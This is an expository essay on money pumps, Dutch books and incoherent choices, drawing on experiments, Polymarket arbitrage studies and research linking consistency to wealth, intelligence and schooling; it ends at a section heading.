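Arkes and colleagues found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitivity, but none demonstrated that anyone had continually exploited a person through a cycle among three or more options. The person who started *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, had tried for months to think of a convincing case. Bank overdraft fees and the exploitation of addiction came close, but they looked more like swindles or personal failings than a series of trades the victim was glad to make. Some commenters proposed casinos, but others replied that a gambler who enjoys the game is paying for entertainment, like someone buying a cinema ticket.

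One obstacle is that a trader has to know the victim's preferences in some detail. In the laboratory, people write down their choices and prices and promise to honour them, but a shopkeeper sees only what a customer buys and would have to discover a cycle by making offers, most of which would fail. The trades also have to cost little to arrange. In the example with P and D, the trader makes 2 coins from three trades, so if each trade costs more than two thirds of a coin in time, postage or fees, the trader loses money too.

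The victim must also be willing to swap what they have for whatever they would pick in a free choice, and people often aren't. *Against Dutch Book Arguments* (MacIver 2016) points out that picking A over B when you have neither is different from giving up B to get A. Someone may prefer A in a free choice but keep B out of familiarity, and a strong enough attachment to what one already has will stop any cycle of trades. People also tend to demand more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. If the person in the example asks 6 for D when they own it but would pay only 3.50 for it, the trader can't sell them D for enough to cover the 4 needed to buy back P.

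Memory can also protect people from money pumps. In the simple money pump, a person judges each offer without regard to earlier ones, but MacIver notes that people can make it a rule to stop trading once they see they are going in a circle. Their preferences may still form a cycle when they are asked about each pair separately. Chu and Chu's participants couldn't refuse to trade, so they changed their answers. Loomes and colleagues think most people protect themselves with even cruder rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email. These rules work without making people's preferences more consistent.

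Competition can protect people who have none of these defences. In the example, the trader charges 6 for D, which pays a little under 4 on average. A rival could sell D for 5 and still make money, and a third trader could sell it for 4.50. Once the price is close to what D costs to supply, the person can buy D, swap it for P and sell P at almost no loss, however much they were willing to pay for D. Participants in a laboratory experiment lack this protection because the experimenter has no rivals.

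Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a result of this kind for a model economy. Their consumers can have unusual preferences over time and any beliefs, however mistaken, about their own future behaviour. A monopolist could exploit some of them, but in competitive equilibrium nobody makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. Real markets differ from the model, notably in having trading costs. In a 2004 version, Yariv and Laibson conclude that when trades are costly, such losses are plausible only for people who wrongly predict their own behaviour. Trading costs therefore make a money pump less profitable for the trader, but they also allow someone to lose money through a cycle of trades when no trader is making an unusual profit.

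MacIver also asks whether it would be worth making one's preferences consistent just to be safe. He compares the risk of a pump to the risk of being attacked, which is not a good enough reason never to go outside. Few of the people we deal with are hostile. Complete consistency could take a great deal of effort, he argues, because it requires knowing all one's options at once and solving problems that quickly become too large to compute. Thirty goods, for instance, can form more than a billion combinations. He doesn't claim to have shown that this effort outweighs the losses from being pumped, only that nobody has shown the opposite.

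The experiments support MacIver on one point, since waiting until you lose money and then fixing the problem seems to cost little. The people whom Chu and Chu money-pumped needed fewer than two losing rounds, on average, to correct their choices, and most of them then answered consistently about new bets too. But consistency sometimes takes little effort. Anyone who ranks options by a single score, such as price per kilogram, gets transitive preferences without checking any combinations. It is harder to find a consistent ranking that also reflects everything the person cares about. MacIver also counts only losses to hostile traders, but the shopper who bought the right baskets on the wrong days overspent without being exploited.

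### Cycles, changes of mind and deception

Not everyone who repeatedly loses money has cyclic preferences. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion describes an acquaintance who would buy a new games console, realize he couldn't pay his rent, and sell the console for much less than he had paid. A few months later he would do it again, and his friends liked getting the cheap consoles. If he pays $400 and sells for $250, he loses $150 each time and ends up without a console.

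This money pump works without cyclic preferences. He prefers the console to the money on the day he buys it, and the money to the console when the rent is due. At each moment, his ranking of everything he might own could be transitive. Reordering his preferences on any one day wouldn't help him much, but predicting how he will feel at the end of the month would. He seems to be the kind of consumer Yariv and Laibson have in mind, who loses money because he misjudges his own future behaviour.

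Stable and changing preferences can lead to the same trades, so a record of the trades isn't always enough to tell them apart. Another commenter mentions people who borrow against their salary every month for decades. Someone who pays $50 a month to get $500 two weeks early spends $600 a year, and could stop for good by saving $500 once. If they always value money now far more than money later, and would make the same decision in advance, their preferences are consistent and the loan is an expensive purchase. If every month they plan to stop and then borrow again, their preferences are changing over time.

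Deception can exploit an animal without relying on inconsistent preferences. A cuckoo lays its egg in a reed warbler's nest, the chick pushes out the warblers' own eggs, and the warblers spend weeks feeding the chick. The warblers' preferences may be entirely coherent, because they want to feed their own young but mistake the cuckoo's egg for one of theirs.

In a Dutch book, by contrast, the victim loses whatever the facts turn out to be. The cuckoo's success depends on a fact that the warbler doesn't know, so nobody could tell from the warbler's beliefs and preferences alone that it would lose its brood. Many confidence tricks also depend on the victim not knowing something, so their success is no evidence that people have cyclic preferences.

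Because of these differences, an animal that repeatedly loses food is not necessarily incoherent. Researchers have found cycles in the choices of honeybees, gray jays and nematode worms, but they did not then charge the animals for going round them, and perhaps no experiment has run a full money pump on any animal. The worms would be poor candidates because each stopped moving after a single choice. Capuchins that trade tokens for food would be better, because an experimenter could give a monkey one food and keep offering to swap it for another, for a token each time, until the monkey had its original food back.

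If the jay with the clearest cycle in Waite's study accepted swaps as often as it made the matching choices, and a small fee made no difference to it, an experimenter making repeated offers would need four or five, on average, to take it through the full cycle. The bird would pay three fees per cycle. But a mixture of consistent rankings fits this jay's choices perfectly, so even a successful money pump wouldn't show that its preferences were cyclic at any moment. To show that, the experimenter would need to complete the cycle more often than changes of mind could explain, or before the bird had time to change its mind. The jay might also eat a raisin it had already taken instead of swapping it.

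## Incoherent probability judgements and betting

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for someone whose probabilities are incoherent. The person only has to buy and sell bets at prices that match those probabilities, and doesn't have to trade in a circle back to what they started with. The best-known pattern of judgement that would expose such a person to a sure loss is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them is to be true at all.

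### A Dutch book from two judgements

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.20 to thunder tomorrow but 0.30 to thunder and rain together. Every day with thunder and rain is a day with thunder, so thunder and rain can't be more likely than thunder. A bookmaker sells this person a ticket on thunder and rain for 0.30 and buys a ticket on thunder from them for 0.20. Each ticket pays 1.00 if it wins.

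| | Thunder and rain | Thunder, no rain | No thunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket on both | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Sells the ticket on thunder | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Collects on the ticket on both | +1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays out on the ticket on thunder | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Result | −0.10 | −1.10 | −0.10 |

The person loses at least 0.10 whatever the weather. This guaranteed loss, for each 1.00 staked on a ticket, is a simple measure of how incoherent the judgements are. By this measure, the person who gave both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 was twice as incoherent, with a guaranteed loss of 0.20. But the measure makes mistakes about rare events look small. Someone who gives thunder a probability of 0.001 and thunder with rain 0.002 is sure to lose only 0.001.

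### How common the fallacy is

In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told students about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second option.

Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the question with 361 students and found lower rates. Some students answered alone and others after talking in twos or threes. Some received $4 only if they answered correctly, and the rest received $2 whatever they said. These are the shares that chose the feminist bank teller:

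| | $2 for any answer | $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In threes | 26% | 10% |

The researchers conclude that economists don't need to worry much about the fallacy. But they told the students in the $4 group that there was a correct answer, which may have prompted them to look for a catch. Discussion also helped less than it could have. If any member who saw the answer had always convinced the others, groups of three playing for $4 would have been wrong about 4% of the time instead of 10%.

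How often people commit the conjunction fallacy depends so much on the question that no one figure describes it. When Charness and colleagues left the word "single" out of Linda's description, errors among students who answered alone for a flat fee fell from 58% to 36%. In an experiment Klaus Fiedler published in 1988, more than 80% of students committed the fallacy when asked for probabilities, but only 20% did when asked for relative frequencies.

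Some apparent errors may also come from how people interpret the wording. If people hear "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist", they can coherently think it less likely than "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist".

### Bets on conjunctions

Betting experiments can reduce this ambiguity, because people have to consider when each bet would pay. Sides, Osherson and colleagues, in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (2002), used bets and worded the combined statements so that they could only mean both parts were true. People committed the fallacy as often when betting as when judging probabilities. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy* (2004), also discouraged people from reading "p" as "p and not q", and people still often committed the fallacy. In *The conjunction fallacy under probability and betting instructions*, a study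 from Rice University, half the participants bet on one of two future events for an actual payoff. They committed the fallacy about as often as those who only judged which event was more probable. Sides also worked at Rice, so the Rice study may not be independent evidence.

*Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose a sequence of colours. Students won $25 if their sequence appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does, yet 65% of the students chose the longer one, perhaps because it looks more typical of a mostly green die. This cut their chance of winning from about one in eight to about one in twelve, and reduced their average winnings by about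 a dollar.

Charness and colleagues nearly halved the errors about Linda by paying $4 for a correct answer, while real bets made very little difference. The likely reason is that a bet pays if the event happens, whether or not the choice was logical. Most students who chose the longer sequence would have lost with the shorter one too, so the result would have taught them little.

Choosing the worse of two bets also falls short of accepting a Dutch book. The students with the die risked no money of their own, and to guarantee them a loss, a bookmaker would have had to get them to sell the better bet as well as buy the worse one. Their choices suggest that some people would accept both trades, but don't show how large the guaranteed loss would be.

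### Expert forecasts

*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) notes that even experts may be incoherent. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 professional analysts. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would be suspended, and gave higher probabilities on average. But different analysts judged the two statements, so each analyst may have been coherent.

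A better test is to ask the same person about a hypothesis and its opposite. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* discusses an earlier experiment by Gaëlle Villejoubert and David Mandel, whose participants gave pairs of probabilities that added up to 0.916 on average instead of 1. A bookmaker who bought both tickets at those prices would make a sure profit of 0.084. The average guaranteed loss per person was at least that large, and could have been larger because totals above and below 1 offset each other in the average. If one person's total were 1.1 and another's 0.9, the average would be 1, but a bookmaker could take 0.1 from each.

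Forecasters can use such inconsistencies to improve their predictions. The simplest method replaces each person's numbers with the closest coherent ones. For the judgements about thunder, those are 0.25 and 0.25. Suppose we score each forecast by its squared error, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

| | Thunder and rain | Thunder, no rain | No thunder |
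|---|---|---|---|
| Total squared error before correction | 1.130 | 0.730 | 0.130 |
| Total squared error after correction | 1.125 | 0.625 | 0.125 |

Bets based on the original forecasts lost money in every possible outcome. The corrected forecasts also score better than the originals in every outcome, but the improvement is tiny in two of the three cases.

Another method gives less weight to people whose numbers need more correction, because they are probably less credible. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* tested this on nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. The combined forecasts were significantly more accurate than when everyone's numbers were corrected and then weighted equally. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and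 colleagues extended the approach by using each person's answers to several related questions to decide how much their forecast of one event should count. This doesn't require a record of how well each person has forecast in the past.

Coherence doesn't guarantee knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about an election can give each of two candidates a 50% chance and be coherent. Giving more weight to the judgements of more coherent people works only if, in practice, those who know more or take more care also contradict themselves less.

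### Noisy memory

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts argue in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) that people do follow probability theory, but with random errors. On their account, we judge how likely something is by counting remembered examples, and we misread each one with some small probability d. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

(1 − 2d) · P + d

Suppose someone remembers ten days, one with both thunder and rain and nine with neither. They misread each day 10% of the time, so they count an average of 0.9 real thunder days and 0.9 false ones, and their average estimate of the probability of thunder is 0.18 instead of 0.10. To judge the probability of thunder and rain together, they count again and make new errors. The two estimates have the same average, but the one for thunder and rain is higher 34% of the time, so noise alone can produce the conjunction fallacy. If two of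 the ten days had thunder and only one of those had rain, the rate would fall to 16%, because the errors would have to reverse a real difference between the counts.

If the error rate is the same for both statements, noise can't make people commit the conjunction fallacy more than 50% of the time, but 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's students committed it. Costello and Watts therefore allow for more errors with more complicated statements. If the person misreads "thunder and rain" 20% of the time, their average estimate of its probability rises to 0.26, and they commit the fallacy 57% of the time.

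According to other theories, people combine probabilities by the wrong rule. For example, someone who gives thunder 0.1 and rain 0.5 might average them and give 0.3 to thunder and rain together, which is more than thunder alone. In one such model, by Håkan Nilsson and colleagues, noise sometimes hides the fallacy by lowering the combined estimate. Costello and Watts point out that this model predicts that people whose judgements vary less will commit the fallacy more often, whereas their own account predicts the opposite.

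Their account also implies that noise should cancel out in some combinations of judgements. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always 0. If every estimate contains the same kind of noise, the average result should still be 0, and Costello and Watts found that people's averages came very close. This is impressive evidence that people's judgements follow probability theory apart from the noise. But the extra errors that would explain the highest fallacy rates would also move the average away from 0 for most pairs of events, so the theory can't easily explain both those rates and averages so close to 0.

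### Sampling from a coherent model

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose instead that the mind contains a coherent model of the world but can't read probabilities off it directly. It draws a few imagined or remembered cases and counts how many fit. Small samples often give extreme results, such as none out of eight, so people adjust towards one half. If M of N cases fit, the estimate is

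(M + β) / (N + 2β)

where β sets the strength of the adjustment. With eight cases and β = 1, a person who finds no thunder says 0.1, not 0. The average estimate is 0.8 × P + 0.1, exactly as in the example of noisy memory with 10% errors. The two accounts therefore predict the same average judgements about single events, about "A and B", and about "A or B".

The noisy-memory and sampling accounts differ on conditional probabilities. In the example of the ten remembered days, the correct probability of rain on a day with thunder is 1, because the only thunder day was rainy. With noisy memory, about half the days the person counts as thunder days had no thunder, so the average answer is about 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. With sampling, the person imagines eight thunder days, all of them rainy, and answers 9/10. Zhu and colleagues report that their model predicted people's average judgements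 better in two experiments. Either account can better explain how much one person's answers vary, depending on how many cases we assume people sample.

Sampling could also explain why coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Earlier studies had generally found no link between coherence and accuracy, but *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* found a positive one. On the sampling account, someone who considers more cases gets closer to the truth and contradicts themselves less. The study claims only that this account is sufficient to explain the results.

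Someone with a coherent inner model can still be exploited if they bet on the probabilities they report. Suppose there are three candidates, and a person's estimates average 0.8 × P + 0.1 for each. The three estimates add up to 1.10 on average, so a bookmaker who sold this person a ticket on every candidate would gain about 0.10. For two complementary outcomes, both accounts predict an average total of 1, so neither explains Villejoubert and Mandel's 0.916. Villejoubert and Mandel attributed it to people confusing the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

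### Sure profits on Polymarket

A bookmaker has to find out a person's probabilities before exploiting them, but the prices on a prediction market are public. Polymarket, the largest prediction market during the 2024 US election, sells "yes" and "no" tickets on future events, and each winning ticket pays $1. If "yes" tickets on the only three candidates cost 40, 35 and 20 cents, a trader can buy all three for 95 cents and be sure of receiving $1. If they cost 45, 35 and 25 cents, the three "no" tickets should cost about $1.95 in total and will pay $2, because two of the candidates must lose.

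Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for such trades in public records covering markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They estimate that traders made about $39.6 million:

| Trades | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Buying "yes" and "no" on one outcome for less than $1 | $5.9 million |
| Selling "yes" and "no" on one outcome for more than $1 | $4.7 million |
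| Buying "yes" on all outcomes of an event | $11.1 million |
| Buying "no" on all outcomes of an event | $17.3 million |
| Selling "yes" or "no" on all outcomes of an event | $0.6 million |
| Combining tickets from two related markets | $0.1 million |

The most successful account made about $2 million from 4,049 transactions, and the top ten together made about a fifth of the total. To find related markets, the researchers had a language model screen more than 46,000 pairs of election markets, then checked the likely ones by hand. Only 13 pairs had the right logical connection, and traders had exploited five of them.

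These profits weren't entirely safe. A trader has to buy each ticket separately, and the price of the last one may rise before the set is complete. Saguillo and colleagues also counted all of an account's purchases within about an hour as one trade. Someone might buy "yes" for 40 cents, see the news change, and buy "no" for 50 cents twenty minutes later. The 10-cent profit is certain only after the second purchase.

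Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used much stricter criteria and found only $291,424 in sure profits for the same year. They counted a trade only if someone bought a complete set of tickets within ten minutes, or bought tickets and exchanged them through Polymarket's own conversion system within about ten seconds. They left out pairs of "yes" and "no" tickets on the same outcome, because Polymarket treats these as two views of a single list of offers. In a week of data with over 300 million messages, they found just 20 mismatches between the two views. Much of the $10.6 million that Saguillo and colleagues attribute to yes-no pairs therefore probably came from prices that moved between purchases. The lower figure is better evidence of sure profits, although it misses anyone who assembled a set slowly.

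Incoherent prices last longer where they are harder to profit from. Polymarket lets traders immediately exchange "no" tickets on several outcomes for cash and "yes" tickets, but not the reverse. In samples from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 profitable mispricings that traders could cash in this way and 2,098 that they couldn't.

Price differences between platforms can also persist. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, found that prices for the same event differed by 2–4% on average. A trader who buys "yes" on one platform and "no" on another can't collect until the result is known, and a 3% profit is unattractive if it ties up money for a year. The two bets may also have different terms. Two markets on New York's highest temperature used different weather stations, so both bets could lose.

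### Incoherent prices from coherent traders

None of this shows that individual traders were incoherent. Suppose three teams are competing, and each has a fan who gives their own team a 40% chance and the others 30% each. Each fan pays 38 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if their own team wins, and makes no other bets. All three have coherent beliefs, and each expects to gain 2 cents. But the seller collects $1.14 and pays out only $1, so together the fans are sure to lose 14 cents, although none faces a sure loss alone. Condorcet's voters had the same problem, since their majority preferences formed a cycle when no individual's did. A price can also be out of date because someone made an offer before the news changed and hasn't withdrawn it.

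Coherent prices are equally weak evidence that traders are coherent. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) examined 75 million snapshots of offers in 3,042 basketball markets and found only seven chances to make a sure profit during games. A few fast traders could produce that result by correcting every mispricing they see, even if everyone else in the market would judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

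## Studies of ability, consistency and loss in populations

Most experiments on individual people have used students or small groups, and market prices provide little information about any one trader. With larger and more varied samples, researchers can test whether inconsistent people end up worse off and whether people with greater ability are more consistent.

### The search for costs

Psychologists often take it for granted that incoherence is costly. Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence by searching the literature on each kind of incoherence:

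| Kind of incoherence | Publications | Evidence of a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences | 107 | No case of continual exploitation |
| Preference reversals | 1,036 | Four studies tested for a cost |
| Framing effects | 11, plus 237 citing a review of the field | A few negotiation studies, indirectly |
| Effects of adding an option | 200 | None |

Arkes and colleagues also wrote to about 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list, asking for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. Those who replied suggested ten studies. Arkes and colleagues thought only one, the betting experiment by Bonini and colleagues, deserved a closer look, and its bets were hypothetical.

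They acknowledge that a lack of evidence of harm does not show that incoherence is harmless. Researchers may not have looked because the answer seemed obvious, or may have looked, found nothing and not published. The first explanation fits preference reversals better, because hardly any of the 1,036 publications tested for harm, and the experimenters who ran money pumps did take money from people, at least until those people corrected their answers. The search is therefore good evidence that nobody has shown lasting exploitation, but weak evidence that incoherence is harmless.

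Arkes and colleagues also cite two studies in which coherence brought no benefit. In one, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, how common prostate cancer is, how accurate the screening test is, and how likely a man with a positive result is to have the disease. The researchers checked whether each person's answers were consistent with one another and whether they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. But with only 125 people, a true correlation of 0.1 or 0.15 could easily produce that result.

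In the other study, Berg, Eckel and Johnson gave more than 800 people 72 decision problems. Those who violated expected utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who didn't. Average earnings are a doubtful measure of success, because a person who always takes the safe option is consistent but earns less. However, the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk, so caution probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

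False beliefs can be harmful even when they are coherent. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, and assigns a 1% probability that it does, is coherent. Arkes and colleagues point out that Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa held a similar belief, and that its failure to provide timely treatment led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

### Good rules that produce inconsistent choices

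Arkes and colleagues go further and argue that sensible rules can lead to incoherent choices. Besides the forager in Houston, McNamara and Steer's model, they use an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. Adding an apple changes his choice between an apple and nothing, which violates independence. But he is following one rule throughout, never to take the last item. As with McNamara's forager, a finer description of the options makes his choices consistent, here by treating the last apple as a different option from one of two, so the example doesn't show that incoherence can be useful.

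Their argument about simple rules is more persuasive. Suppose someone chooses between two investments by comparing features that predict how well each will do. A linear rule gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted values, so its choices are always transitive. A lexicographic rule, like the one that can produce Tversky's cycle, takes the features one at a time and stops at the first one that decides the choice. But in a study of 51 decision environments, the conditions under which both kinds of rule make the same choice held in 90–97% of comparisons. When people have to estimate the weights from a few past cases, the lexicographic rule is also likely to predict better. A person who uses it may therefore lose very little by occasionally choosing in a cycle.

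Arkes and colleagues, like MacIver, argue that complete consistency would take too much effort. They imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances, or 3,000 beliefs, which make about 4.5 million pairs. They say that checking one pair a second would take over six years of eight-hour days, but it would actually take 156 such days. Checking pairs isn't enough, however, because beliefs can be consistent two at a time and still be inconsistent together, as when someone believes that Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Carl and Carl is taller than Ann. Checking all of the roughly 4.5 billion sets of three at the same rate would take more than 400 years.

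### Consistency and wealth in Dutch households

The best evidence that consistent people are better off comes from the Netherlands. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave a budget task to 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. In each of 25 rounds, people divided points between two accounts with different prices. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of its two accounts at random, and paid €0.25 for each point in that account.

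Suppose someone could buy 100 points in the first account, 50 in the second, or a mixture. A cautious person could buy about 33 points in each and be sure of about €8. A bolder person could buy all 100 in the first account, for an even chance of €25 or nothing. Either approach can be perfectly consistent across the 25 rounds.

The average efficiency index, where 1 means full consistency, was 0.881. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier experiment, even though its 50 rounds gave them more opportunities to contradict themselves. Among the Dutch participants, the highest income group scored 3.3 percentage points higher than the lowest, after allowing for other characteristics. The most educated group scored 2.6 points higher than the least educated, and men scored 2.4 points higher than women. People aged 50 to 64 and those over 65 both scored about 5 points lower than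 those under 35.

Choi and colleagues then compared the score of whoever mainly handled each household's finances with the household's wealth, excluding pensions. In their main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation, age and family structure. Other versions of the analysis gave 15–19%. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with values from about 3% to more than 30%.

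To test whether the consistent households had other advantages that explained the link between consistency and wealth, the researchers added controls and checked whether the link weakened. It barely changed when they added earlier years' income, or measures of attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan. This makes those explanations less likely, but it can't rule out advantages that the survey didn't measure, such as inheritance.

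Wealth could also make people more consistent. Dividing points between two accounts is much like dividing savings between two investments, and richer people have had more practice at that. The results for age are some evidence against this explanation, since people over 50 have usually handled money for decades longer than people under 35 but scored lower. However, the older people may have scored lower because they found the computer task harder.

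Even if consistency leads to wealth, inconsistent households aren't necessarily losing money through their contradictions. Choi and colleagues take the consistency score as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions. In their data, households that scored one standard deviation higher were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home, and Dutch tax law strongly favours people who buy with a mortgage. Someone who rents may be poorer for missing that tax advantage, but renting isn't itself incoherent.

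The efficiency index can't detect every bad decision. Someone who puts all their points in the first account every time gets a perfect score of 1, even when that account is the more expensive one. Since both accounts are equally likely to pay, this person could always have had the same chance of a larger prize by choosing the cheaper account. To catch such mistakes, the researchers also scored each person's choices together with their mirror images, in which the two accounts swap places, and the average score fell to 0.733. This stricter score did not improve their predictions of wealth once they knew the ordinary one.

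### Are abler people more consistent?

Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared people's scores on intelligence tests with their answers to reasoning problems. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, studies by them and others have generally found correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 between test scores and performance on problems about probability and scientific reasoning. Some biases seem unrelated to ability, including myside bias, the tendency to judge arguments more favourably when they support one's own opinions. This bias can make people inconsistent, because they apply different standards to equally good arguments.

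Those correlations partly reflect the unreliability of the tests. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Atlanta. Scores on seven conjunction problems like the one about Linda had a correlation of 0.40 with scores on a test of completing number series. The reliability of the two tests, a measure of how well the items in each agree with one another, was 0.69 and 0.86. The standard correction for this gives

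0.40 / √(0.69 × 0.86) = 0.52

Burgoyne and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate one factor shared by all their intelligence tests and another shared by three of their reasoning tests. The two factors correlated at 0.54. One reason may be that both kinds of test require people to control their attention, for instance to suppress a tempting first answer.

The reasoning factor mainly reflected the conjunction problems. It accounted for 74% of the differences between people's scores on these, 33% on problems where a stereotype conflicted with the make-up of a group, and 11% on a test of logical rules about cards. None of the tests involved preferences, so the figure of 0.54 is evidence that intelligent people have more coherent beliefs about probability, but not that their preferences are more consistent.

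The researchers also left out a fourth reasoning test, because abler people did worse on it. One of its problems asked how likely someone who tests positive for skin cancer is to have it, if 1% of people have the disease and the test is right 99.5% of the time. Among 100,000 people, 995 would have cancer and test positive, while 495 would test positive without having it, so the correct answer is about 67%. Someone who ignores how rare the disease is and answers 99.5% is off by about 33 points, while someone who guesses 50% is off by only 17. This may explain why abler people's answers were further from the truth, though Stanovich and West had found the same pattern and its cause is uncertain.

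A recent twin study suggests a much closer link between rationality and intelligence. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, describes how Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh analysed test results from 1,570 twins. He measured rationality with the Cognitive Reflection Test. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Bates found that a single general ability explained performance on both this test and the intelligence tests, with no need for a separate factor for rationality.

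However, people can get the price of the ball wrong without contradicting any of their other choices. The Cognitive Reflection Test is also a poor guide to the consistency of preferences. Among 467 people whom Choi and colleagues scored on both this test and the budget task, the correlation was only 0.19. They mention a similar result from a study by Burks and others, which offered people lists of choices, such as a gamble against steadily rising sums of money. A consistent person switches from the gamble to the money at most once, and the correlation between intelligence and choosing this way was about 0.22.

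| Measure of ability | Measure of coherence or reasoning | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence factor | Factor from three reasoning tests | 0.54 |
| Pattern puzzles | Conjunction problems | 0.39 |
| Pattern puzzles | Stereotype problems | 0.33 |
| Pattern puzzles | Logical rules about cards | 0.19 |
| Intelligence tests | Switching at most once in a list of gambles | 0.22 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | Efficiency index | 0.19 |

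If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that someone in the top half for intelligence has a 68% chance of also being in the top half for reasoning. With a correlation of 0.19, the chance is 56%, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Part of the difference between the two correlations comes from the correction for unreliable tests, which raises only the first.

Ability may also be associated with particular preferences. In 2013 Daniel Benjamin, Sebastian Brown and Jesse Shapiro reported that Chilean high-school students with higher test scores were less likely to turn down small, favourable gambles or to be impatient over short delays. A person can be consistently cautious or consistently impatient, so neither habit is incoherent in itself. But economists regard extreme caution about small gambles as anomalous, because it is hard to reconcile with maximizing expected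 utility over one's total wealth.

Where more able people score higher on a test of consistency, they may just understand the instructions sooner or make fewer slips, without having more coherent preferences. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, people became more consistent just by facing the same choices again. An ability test taken on the first day might predict who understands a new task quickly, but not who would be consistent after a month of practice.

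### A schooling experiment in Malawi

To test whether education itself makes people more consistent, researchers need to change how much of it people get. Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues did this in Malawi, where secondary school isn't free, and published the results in *Science* in 2018. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*, in 2012 they randomly chose classes in 33 public schools and gave each girl in them about $70 in fees and cash over one year, provided she stayed in school.

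Four years later, the girls did two budget tasks. In one they divided money between safer and riskier options, and in the other between earlier and later payments. Girls who had been in ninth grade when they got the money scored 3.3 percentage points higher for consistency on the first task than similar girls who got none, and 3.1 points higher on the second. The effect is about as large as the gap between the highest and lowest income groups in the Netherlands. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2016) had named rationality as a subject of their first paper in *Pre-Analysis Plan for “The Impacts of Female Education”* while the follow-up survey was still going on, so they didn't pick this outcome after seeing the results.

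J-PAL reports no such effect for girls who had been in tenth grade. They had received the same support, but it hadn't improved their schooling. Ninth graders who received it had become less likely to drop out and more likely to pass the national exam. This suggests that schooling, rather than the money, produced the effect. The comparison between grades is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the researchers didn't assign girls to grades at random.

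Staying in school can't be the whole explanation either. The support lowered the dropout rate among ninth graders by 8.3 percentage points. If only the girls it kept in school had benefited, their consistency scores would have had to rise by about 40 points each to raise the average by 3.3. The comparison group averaged just over 80 out of 100, so a rise that large is implausible. Other girls must have benefited too, perhaps because they missed fewer days or studied harder for the exam.

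The experiment suggests that education can make people more consistent, at least on budget tasks. It's less clear whether education did this by making them more intelligent, because measured changes in cognitive ability, personality, and attitudes to risk and delay together explained only about a third of the improvement.

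## Comparisons between species and a survey of experts

Within our own species, people with greater ability tend to be slightly more consistent. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that the reverse is often true between species, with simpler animals choosing more coherently than humans. The philosopher António Zilhão writes in *Cognition and Rationality* that Stanovich thinks models of optimal choice describe simple animals better than they describe people. On this view, people break the axioms because their minds are complex, not because they lack the computing power to follow them.

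### Context, symbols and second thoughts

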